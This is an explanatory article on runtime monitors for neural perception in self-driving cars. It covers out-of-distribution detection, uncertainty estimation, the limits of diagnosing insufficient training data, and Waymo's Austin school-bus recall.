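After the extra training, the controller crashed 26% less often without the monitor, but the vehicle crashed 18% more often with the monitor running. Crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while crashes that it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. The controller had learned to avoid many situations that the monitor handled well, but it got into more that the monitor handled badly.

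The vehicle with version 5 was less safe than the one with version 2 at all four levels of traffic, though only slightly in the lightest. It was safer than the vehicle with version 1 at every level, so further training doesn't always make the vehicle less safe. With the monitor, the average crash rate across the four levels rose from 0.154 per kilometre for version 2 to 0.174 for version 5. Combining version 5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on version 2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

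These were very bad drivers, and even version 5 without its monitor crashed about once every two to three kilometres. The monitor's braking also couldn't cause an accident in this set-up, though it might on a real road. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

Engineers therefore cannot rely on measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying the share it misses by each new controller's failure rate. Retraining affects monitors inside the network more directly, because their boxes describe the internal values of one trained network and engineers have to rebuild them. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

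## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

Many monitors raise an alarm when an input, or the network's response to it, differs from the training data. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) explain why engineers use this approach in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*. Nobody can write down what correct perception is, so a monitor can check correctness only indirectly, by looking for inputs that are far from the labelled data. This assumes that a network is usually right on familiar inputs and usually wrong on unfamiliar ones, and either assumption can fail.

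This table uses the example of a network that reads traffic signs in a car sold in Europe. The two errors come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary speed-limit sign in daylight | A sign in the training data that the network failed to learn, because engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score |
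| Unfamiliar input | A stop sign half covered in snow, which the network still reads correctly | A Chinese sign, which the network reads as a European one |

A monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar inputs accepts both signs in the first row and rejects both in the second. It catches the error on the Chinese sign, but it misses the error on the unlearned sign and rejects a correct reading of the snowy one.

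### How many errors would a perfect detector catch?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch the network's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. They introduce the idea of a model scope, the set of inputs the network handles correctly. An ideal monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside that scope, whether or not they resemble the training data.

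They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They brightened the test photographs for a network that sorts small images into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. These figures don't show at what brightness the photographs become out-of-distribution. At a factor of 2, a monitor that rejected every photograph would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

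Guérin and colleagues then worked out how many errors a perfect unfamiliarity detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which test images were familiar. They used 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two networks for each. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some contained small changes designed to make the network fail. New classes should be the easiest case, since the network has no correct label to give, so every alarm is justified. Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share in tests with the other two kinds of unfamiliar image.

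The share of errors that occur on familiar inputs could be much higher on a road, because it depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a new kind of object, and a detector is wrong on all of those frames and on 1% of the rest. In 100,000 frames, it makes about 1,000 errors on familiar frames and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar frames would catch only about 9% of these errors.

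Judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs can also lead developers to choose the wrong one. Among six real monitors, one that draws boxes around the network's internal values caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues accept the argument and add that many detectors built to find unfamiliar inputs can still serve as error monitors. They say developers should judge these detectors by how well they predict the network's errors.

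### Two common scores

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these shares, and a monitor that uses it raises an alarm when it is low. If the stop-arm detector's logits are 4 for "arm out" and 1 for "arm not out", the shares are about 95% and 5%. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same shares because only the difference between them matters. The score therefore measures how far the top label's logit is above the others, and it can be high even when no known label fits the input.

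In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network reported a digit with a probability of at least 95%. Dividing the logits by 3 before applying softmax made it possible to filter out many of these pictures. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only clothing as unfamiliar data, which is not a sound way to design a monitor.

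The other common score uses features, which are the values in the layer just before the logits. Engineers calculate the average feature vector *μ*_c for each class *c* and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new input with features *e*, the score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class:

min over *c* of (*e* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*_c).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's features are from those it produced in training, accounting for how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9 because the second point breaks the pattern.

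Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the measure that Yatbaz and colleagues used for missed road users. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar ones flagged as the threshold changes. It equals the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the unfamiliar input has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half. If three familiar images have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 3 and 5, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so it would be the same if they made up half of all driving or a millionth of it.

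### What a network's features leave out

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then added pictures of dogs and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect them. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The training hadn't required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Similarly, training a stop-arm detector only on school buses doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a school bus from a yellow lorry parked in front of a stop sign.

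A better distance measure can't help if the features contain no difference to measure. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four networks that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oracle is a simple linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, correctly labelled as such. A real monitor never gets that help, so the oracle's score on new images indicates the best that any feature-based method could do. On the hardest set of unfamiliar photographs, even the oracles could not clearly separate the two groups, though a more complex classifier might find some differences that a linear one misses.

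Real monitors fell well short of the oracles, partly because they give weight to features that don't help. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which combinations of features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that improved detection of one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of two others. Developers would therefore need to know what the car will encounter before they could choose the right features.

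Scores based on logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, on average across 14 networks, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They also tended to flag familiar photographs as unfamiliar if they contained several kinds of object, since more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues rightly count these flags as mistakes in detecting unfamiliar images, but the flags may help catch wrong outputs, because a network is more likely to be wrong when an image is ambiguous.

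They tested most of the popular remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine features and logits | Helped with some networks and image sets, but not consistently |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers | Better detection of most new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10% |
| Add an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", the network put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice |
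| Use larger networks and more training data | Slow gains; on the hardest set, the largest network still left more than 5% of error that no feature-based method could remove |
| Model the distribution of familiar images directly | More accurate models were sometimes worse detectors |

They also tested estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which became less useful for this purpose as the amount of training data grew.

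A one-dimensional example from the paper shows how a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a correct model of the familiar values, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely, although nearly all the unfamiliar values are above 0. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. Under a badly wrong model centred far to the left, values become less likely the further right they are, and the AUROC is about 0.92. But there would be no reason to choose that model without knowing in advance on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

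### What no method can guarantee

Li and colleagues examined existing methods, so a better one might still succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this possibility mathematically. In their setting, a method learns from examples of known data only and must then sort a mixture of known and unknown inputs. Detection is "learnable" if some method's results approach the best achievable as the number of examples grows, for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable if any combination is allowed. This means that without an assumption linking the known data to the unknown, no method can detect everything unfamiliar.

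When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a detector can't reliably sort the ones that could belong to either group. But Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even if the groups never overlap and there is no fixed limit on the number of examples. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries. For instance, a thousand photographs of yellow school buses can't establish whether a white one is a normal variation or something the detector should reject.

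Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every unknown input is more than some distance *τ* from every known one. A monitor that accepts only inputs within *τ* of a training example then never accepts an unknown input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all the known ones. The number of examples needed can be very large, however. If ten features matter and each has ten distinguishable ranges, there are ten billion combinations, though real images may occupy only a small fraction of them. Detection is also possible if the probability of either the known or the unknown inputs changes smoothly from one input to the next and the two groups don't overlap.

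These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unknown data, but a monitor could still catch nearly all fog. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The theorems also assume that the method learns only from the known examples, whereas developers can add outside information by collecting photographs of fog or using a network trained on a wide range of other images.

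Any monitor that reduces an input to one number has a further limit. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, there are different kinds of unfamiliar data whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the training data. A threshold on that score would flag such data no more often than it flags familiar data. Their detector instead takes several measurements while a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, processes the input. In their tests, it matched or beat leading detectors and could also identify the kind of unfamiliar data, which single scores did poorly.

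### Setting the threshold

Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, using examples they already have. A common convention is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. If nearly all of a car's predictions are correct, the monitor will reject about 5% of its frames, or 1,800 an hour at 10 frames a second. The car couldn't stop for each one, so its developers would have to combine evidence from several frames or accept a less sensitive monitor.

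In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters. They exposed 24 combinations of monitor, network and image set to nine threats, such as blur or new classes. For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways: using familiar images alone, or adding examples of that threat, the other eight, or all nine.

The monitors caught errors best when developers tuned the threshold on familiar images plus examples of the threat the monitors would face. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers can't expect comparable results without knowing the threat in advance. They found that a developer who doesn't know it does better to tune on familiar images alone than to add the other eight threats, because a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores so widely that no threshold works well. They also note that developers who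 have examples of a threat would usually add them to the network's training data, which makes the threat less unfamiliar.

Testing the monitor has the same limits as testing the network. A monitor that catches every fallen branch in its test set may still miss other branches, and the test provides no evidence that it would catch a mattress. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the test data, but not that developers could have found it without seeing the unfamiliar examples.

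### Shifts that developers can name

Many road hazards have names, such as fog, darkness, lens flare and lost cargo. Developers can collect examples of these, set a threshold and measure how often the monitor detects them. They may not even need photographs. Hodge and colleagues describe earlier work in which CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, detected unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar classes.

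Unfamiliarity predicts error best when an object belongs to none of the network's classes, because any label the network gives it must be wrong. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method that marks unfamiliar objects in lidar data, with examples including armchairs, fallen branches and packages. In forest scenes, two older methods also marked ordinary tree trunks as unfamiliar, but the new one did not. These selected examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that a monitor can find objects outside the training classes.

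### Large pretrained models on road scenes

Networks trained on large and varied image collections may have features that a driving network never learned. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four families of these networks in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor passes each camera image through the pretrained network and raises an alarm if few of the driving network's training images have similar features. It needs no access to the driving network.

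Most of the training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for separating new Cityscapes images from four kinds of unfamiliar image. The first three monitors use the driving network's own values, and the last two use separate networks.

| Monitor | Real objects on the road | Artificial objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
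| Energy (combines all the logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Largest logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GradNorm (internal values and gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Swin-B network trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Swin-B network from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two monitors have the same architecture and model the training features the same way, so the improvement between them probably comes from Grounding DINO's broader training. This is strong evidence that pretrained models can detect shifts that older scores fail to detect.

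The results were weaker for milder conditions. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best monitor accepted none of the images with dense artificial fog but 36% of those with light fog. It also rejected all the images with artificial rain but accepted 35% of those taken in real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial rain images show drops on the lens, while the real ones show only wet surroundings. Light fog and rain are common, and a network may still work well in them, so accepting these images isn't necessarily a mistake.

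Keser and colleagues also tested whether their monitor predicts errors. They took a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene and ran it on images from Indian roads. They then kept only the images their monitor rated most familiar. The score below is the overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones, averaged over the classes, where 100 is perfect.

| Indian images kept | Overlap score |
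|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 |

The monitor found images on which the network performed better, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points. It separated Indian from Cityscapes images almost perfectly, so it was excellent at detecting unfamiliar images but only modestly useful for predicting errors. This supports Guérin and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues found a closer link to errors with a pretrained network, but they had trained their monitor on examples of the detector's misses.

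A network can also be designed to handle unfamiliar objects. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a detector that sorts objects into harmful and harmless. When its developers added unfamiliar objects to the test, average precision fell from 0.79 to 0.715 for harmful objects and from 0.83 to 0.72 for harmless ones. A monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would have discarded many correct answers. But the test also included familiar objects, so precision on the unfamiliar ones alone may have fallen further.

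Some newer monitors look for signs of error rather than unfamiliarity. This is easier in motion prediction, because a few seconds after the network predicts where a cyclist will go, the sensors record where the cyclist went. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses these recordings to track prediction errors over time and raise an alarm when their pattern changes, with thresholds that depend on the driving situation. The alarm can come only after some predictions have gone wrong, and the paper leaves the car's response to future work.

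For aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal values contain the features that its answer depends on. If they are missing, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal. This suits landing, where a runway should always be in view. It would be much harder to apply to the stop-arm detector, because the same features could be missing whether the arm is folded or the network has failed to detect an extended one.

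## Can a monitor tell a failing component from insufficient training data?

Suppose a monitor correctly raises an alarm because the stop-arm detector reported "arm not out" for a bus with its arm extended. The car can stay where it is without an explanation of the error, but its engineers need one because different causes require different repairs. If they respond to every alarm by collecting more images, they will spend months on some errors that no number of images can fix.

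### Seven causes of the same wrong answer

| Cause | Example with the stop-arm detector | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The training images include no buses in low sun | Collect and label such images, then retrain |
| Wrong labels | People marked half-extended arms as "not out" | Correct the labels and retrain |
| A network unable to represent the answer | The network is too small to learn both ordinary and low-mounted arms | Use a larger or different network |
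| Training choices | Engineers stopped training before the network had learned rare arm positions | Change the settings and retrain on the same images |
| A changed environment | A bus maker introduces a new arm after training | Add images of the new arm, and keep cars away from those buses until then |
| A sensor fault | Dirt on the lens covers the arm | Clean or replace the camera |
| An ambiguous scene | A van hides the arm | Use another viewpoint, or wait whenever the arm might be out |

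Data insufficiency means that an error arises because the training data held too few or unsuitable examples, and that better data would remove it. Missing examples and wrong labels are both forms of it, and a changed environment often is too. Causes can also combine. For example, a small network might handle low-mounted arms if it had thousands of examples, while a larger one might need only a few dozen.

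### Why the monitor's readings can't settle the cause

Suppose the detector shrinks each camera frame to save computing time before classifying it, and none of its training images show low sun. A bus stands in low sun with its arm out. In the shrunken image, the arm is a single dark pixel beside the bus. The detector reports "arm not out" with a confidence of 0.6. The network's internal values are slightly unusual, and the monitor raises an alarm.

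In one possible case, a folded arm in low sun leaves no dark pixel. Whether that pixel is dark then determines the answer, but the training data gave the network no way to learn this. Training on fifty labelled low-sun images would fix the error.

In another version, the bus's mirror leaves the same dark pixel when the arm is folded. Shrinking the image has made the two situations look identical, so 50,000 more images of this size would not help. The engineers have to give the network larger images.

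The shrunken image, the network and its training data are the same in both versions, so any reading a monitor could calculate from them is also the same. The versions differ only in what other low-sun images look like, and nobody has collected those.

The general argument has five steps:

1. An error comes from data insufficiency only if better data would have removed it.
2. That depends on how a different network, trained on the better data, would have handled the same input. Nobody has trained that network.
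3. A runtime monitor calculates its readings from the present input and the present network, and sometimes from stored training data.
4. Two situations can agree on all of these and still differ in what the retrained network would do.
5. The monitor gives the same diagnosis in both situations, so it is wrong about the cause in at least one.

Statisticians call such a quantity "not identifiable" from the available observations. A better formula doesn't help, because the readings don't contain the missing information.

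Some failures can still be diagnosed on the road. A self-test can find a dead camera. If lidar gives the distance to the bus, software can calculate that the arm would cover less than a pixel and conclude that the image is too small. Past diagnoses can also help. If engineers have investigated ten alarms with a certain pattern of readings and fixed eight of them with more training data, the next alarm with that pattern probably also comes from a lack of training data. But this probability comes from the engineers' investigations, which they would have to repeat after retraining because a new network makes different errors.

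### Can ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Many researchers would object that a network can estimate which kind of uncertainty affects its prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the input does not determine the answer. If a monitor could measure the two separately, a high epistemic reading would be a reason to collect data, and a high aleatoric reading would be a sign that the scene is ambiguous.

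The most common tool for this is an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting values. Bayesian methods likewise keep a range of plausible values for a network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If *θ* stands for the parameters of one network and *ŷ* for a numerical prediction from input *x*, the usual decomposition is

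Var(*ŷ* | *x*) = E_θ[Var(*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*)] + Var_θ(E[*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*]).

The first term, the average noise the networks predict, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance between their predictions, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a stopped bus as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, and each predicts a noise variance of 4. The aleatoric estimate is 4 and the epistemic estimate is only 0.4, so more data appears unlikely to help much. But if the bus is really 26 metres away, all five networks underestimate the distance by five to seven metres. The epistemic estimate doesn't reflect this shared error because it measures only how much the networks disagree with one another.

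In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show what a shared error does to the decomposition. They generated data from a known formula,

*y* = sin(1 / (5(*x* + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance *x*⁴. Below *x* = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise is much larger. A correct decomposition should therefore show high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the curve is hard to learn, and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

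The ensemble failed to learn the waves on the left because of regularization, a part of training that discourages complicated functions. It estimated high noise there, although the real noise was close to zero. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there stayed low because all the networks made much the same mistake. An engineer who trusted these estimates would have concluded that the inputs were inherently ambiguous and that further work was pointless.

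The false noise arises because a network learns its noise estimate from how far its predictions are from the answers in the training data. If the real noise has variance *σ*² and the network's prediction is off by *b*, the average squared difference is *σ*² + *b*². The network can't separate the two parts, so its noise estimate includes its own error. In the bus example, networks that always came out 3 metres short would learn a noise variance of about 10 even if the real variance were 1.

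Standard ensembles are also limited in detecting insufficient data. Their networks all train on the same data, so disagreement between them can't show how much the predictions would change with different data. Jiménez and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 fresh datasets from their formula and training networks from 10 random starts on each. A ten-network ensemble reproduced only the variation due to the random starts.

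Every other method they tested also gave lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty than this larger experiment. This was true even of ensembles that train each network on a different random resample of the data, although resampling should have captured more of the missing variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend that developers of safety-critical systems treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and check for systematic error separately, for example on held-out data.

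Even a perfect measurement of epistemic uncertainty would leave the cause open. In their account it has five sources:

- the network can't represent the true answer
- training settles systematically away from the best available network
- another sample of training data would have given different predictions
- another random start would have done so
- the road differs from the training data

More data reduces some of these sources of uncertainty far more than others. Labelling mistakes can look like aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, even though relabelling would remove them. If people mislabel one arm in ten at random, the network learns to be 10% uncertain about such images.

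Researchers also disagree about which errors are aleatoric and which are epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) review the competing definitions in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. In one of their examples, a straight line is fitted to curved data. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because more data would not improve a straight line, while others call it epistemic because a curve would fit better. The shrunken bus image raises a similar question. Its ambiguity is permanent if the network receives only the small image, but an engineer could remove it by supplying a larger one. An engineer who classifies such an error as irreducible may never try a fix that would work.

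Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put inputs in nearly the same order. The true quantities may also rise and fall together, so these correlations alone don't show that the decomposition fails. Checking this requires knowing the true values. To obtain them, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers from known random processes. Across 312 tasks, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible answers had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Relative to that baseline, the methods' estimates were less entangled than earlier studies had suggested.

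The estimates were still not very accurate. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the predictor's expected excess error, which includes systematic error. The best methods could help a developer rank thousands of inputs by how much they need attention, but a correlation of 0.69 is too weak for diagnosing a single alarm. The methods were also tested on tables of numbers, which are much simpler than camera images.

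The most favourable evidence for ensembles comes from medical scans. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of scans in which several experts had outlined the same structures. If the decomposition works, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting unfamiliar scans, and the aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where the experts disagree. This was true for most of the 19 combinations of methods tested, and ensembles did best overall.

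However, in every combination with a separate epistemic component, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so their sum was little more than the aleatoric estimate. The tasks also don't test whether extra scans would have removed an error. When the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly, it is reasonable to collect more data in those conditions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data was sufficient, since the networks can all make the same mistake.

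### Monitors that show where data is thin

Scarce training data near an input doesn't establish that lack of data caused the failure, so a developer can't replace these estimates by measuring how much data lies nearby. A detector with almost no low-sun training images may still fail in low sun for another reason. In the shrunken-image example, lack of data explains the failure when the folded arm leaves no dark pixel but not when the mirror leaves one, even though the data is equally thin in both cases.

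Density measures can also fail to reveal a gap in the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and then added red wine. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.54. A classifier trained on both kinds still reached 0.95, so the measurements did contain the difference, but in combinations of properties that the overall distance didn't capture.

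A density monitor that uses a network's features can also miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of the training examples, as with the dogs and cats. Wizgall and colleagues found that constraining training so that the network better preserves distances between inputs improved the epistemic estimates of several methods, raising their correlation with the true values by about 0.1.

Other monitors describe the conditions in which a component fails. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) ran a public object detector on photographs from real driving and recorded whether it missed any objects in each one. Their monitor groups the photographs by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness, and gives each group a representative image and a readable rule. It linked two of the ten groups to unreliable detection.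 One contains dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contains daytime images of city streets in overcast weather, with particular values of brightness, contrast and sharpness.

The monitor rarely raised an alarm. The paper's results imply that it flagged about 4% of the images in which the detector missed something and 2.5% of the rest. Random alarms caught far more errors but also rejected many more good outputs. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the monitor had little left to catch because they had already excluded the two unreliable groups from the test.

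The readable groups help diagnosis more than a single distance score does, because engineers can look at the night images and decide what to try. But the detector may fail on those images either because it trained on too few dark photographs or because the photographs are too dark to show the cars, and the rule would be the same in both cases.

### Finding the cause offline

Away from the road, engineers can do what the monitor can't, which is to train the other network and test it.

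Engineers would usually start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software. They can then replace one component's output with the correct one. Suppose the car drove past a school bus that had its stop arm out, and the engineers set the detector's output to "arm out" in the replay. If the car still drives past, the fault lies at least partly in a later stage, and new stop-arm images alone won't fix it. If the car waits, the detector's error contributed.

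Replay works only if the car stored enough data and the software gives the same result when it runs again. Once the replayed car acts differently from the real one, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would have received, so continuing the replay requires a simulator. Replay also identifies only the stage where the error arose. If that stage is the detector, engineers still don't know why it failed.

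The most direct test of data insufficiency is to add data and retrain. The engineers collect 50 low-sun images for training and a separate set for testing, because the network could simply memorize the 50 it trained on. Training involves chance, so one repaired network proves little. They might train ten networks with the new images and ten without, each from a different random start. If nine of the first ten handle the missed arm correctly and only one of the other ten does, the new images almost certainly helped. If the images made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 1,800 such experiments.

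A positive result shows that better data can fix the error, but other fixes might have worked too. For example, a larger network might have learned to recognize the arm from the original images. If so, the error could fairly be blamed on either too little data or too small a network. A negative result is harder to interpret, because 50 images may have been too few or of the wrong kind.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jiménez and colleagues could train 200 networks because theirs were tiny, but few developers could train that many full driving models for every error. Continuing to train the existing network on the new images takes less computation, but it tests a different procedure and can make the network worse at other things it had learned.

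A learning curve gives a better idea of how much data would help. The engineers train networks on increasing numbers of low-sun images and measure the error each time. Suppose the networks miss 13% of low-sun arms after training on 500 such images, 9% after 1,000, 7% after 2,000 and 6% after 4,000. These invented figures fit the formula

miss rate = 0.05 + 40/*n*,

where *n* is the number of images. Doubling the data again would reduce the miss rate only to 5.5%, and no amount would bring it below 5%.

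The remaining 5% could come from wrong labels, a small network or images that don't show the arm clearly enough. To find out which, the engineers would have to measure the curve again with corrected labels, a larger network or larger images. A real curve is also noisier than this one, and estimating its lower limit requires a formula that may not hold beyond the measured range. The method needs thousands of images of a condition that engineers suspect is rare in their data. It also measures an average, so it can't show whether a particular missed arm belongs to the 5%.

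Engineers can also remove data. If they suspect that one labelling team marked half-extended arms wrongly, they can retrain without that team's images and check whether the error disappears. This works well for groups of images but is impractical for single ones. The detector has 45,000 training images, and if each training run took an hour, removing them one at a time would take more than five years on one machine.

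Data attribution estimates the effect of each training image without repeated retraining. One approach calculates how the network's parameters would have to change to correct the error, then ranks training images by how strongly they pushed the parameters in the opposite direction. A highly ranked image may be a mislabelled bus. The approximations can be poor for large networks, so engineers should confirm a finding by removing the suspect images and retraining. Neither removal nor attribution can measure the effect of images that nobody collected, which is what engineers need to know when the training data is insufficient.

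Some easy checks can save a lot of training. A second person can label the image without seeing the first label. The engineers can also show people the shrunken image that the network receives. If nobody can tell whether the arm is out, larger images would probably help more than additional ones, although a network can sometimes use details that people overlook.

### The Austin school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin shows that one kind of violation can have several causes. The fault behind the recall made waiting cars drive on to get out of a bus's way. It resulted from the change in how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, combined with an older feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the fault first appeared with the software release of 20 August 2025.

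Waymo's engineers identified this in October, while investigating an increase in such events. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that gives staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of the way. The update corrects how the car weighs its decisions, and nothing in the description suggests a shortage of training data. But it also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses, so nobody could tell from a later change in the number of violations which part worked. The form's separate field for the cause is blank.

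The city's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars on its bus cameras by 20 November, the latest on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported. Those five are weak evidence against the update because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

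In the videos, some cars stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation. Others passed the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm, which could equally result from detecting the arm late. Waymo said that in an earlier incident in Atlanta, the bus was blocking a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the sensors never received the information the car needed.

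NHTSA pressed Waymo for an explanation, and on 24 November the head of its defects office emailed to ask whether the company had a suitable fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's chief safety officer announced a recall in early December and also stressed the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). That rate is relevant to judging the risk, but it doesn't help explain why the cars passed the buses.

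In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director described the session as further testing of the software and said two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that Waymo called it a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" and said its cars had improved materially since the update.

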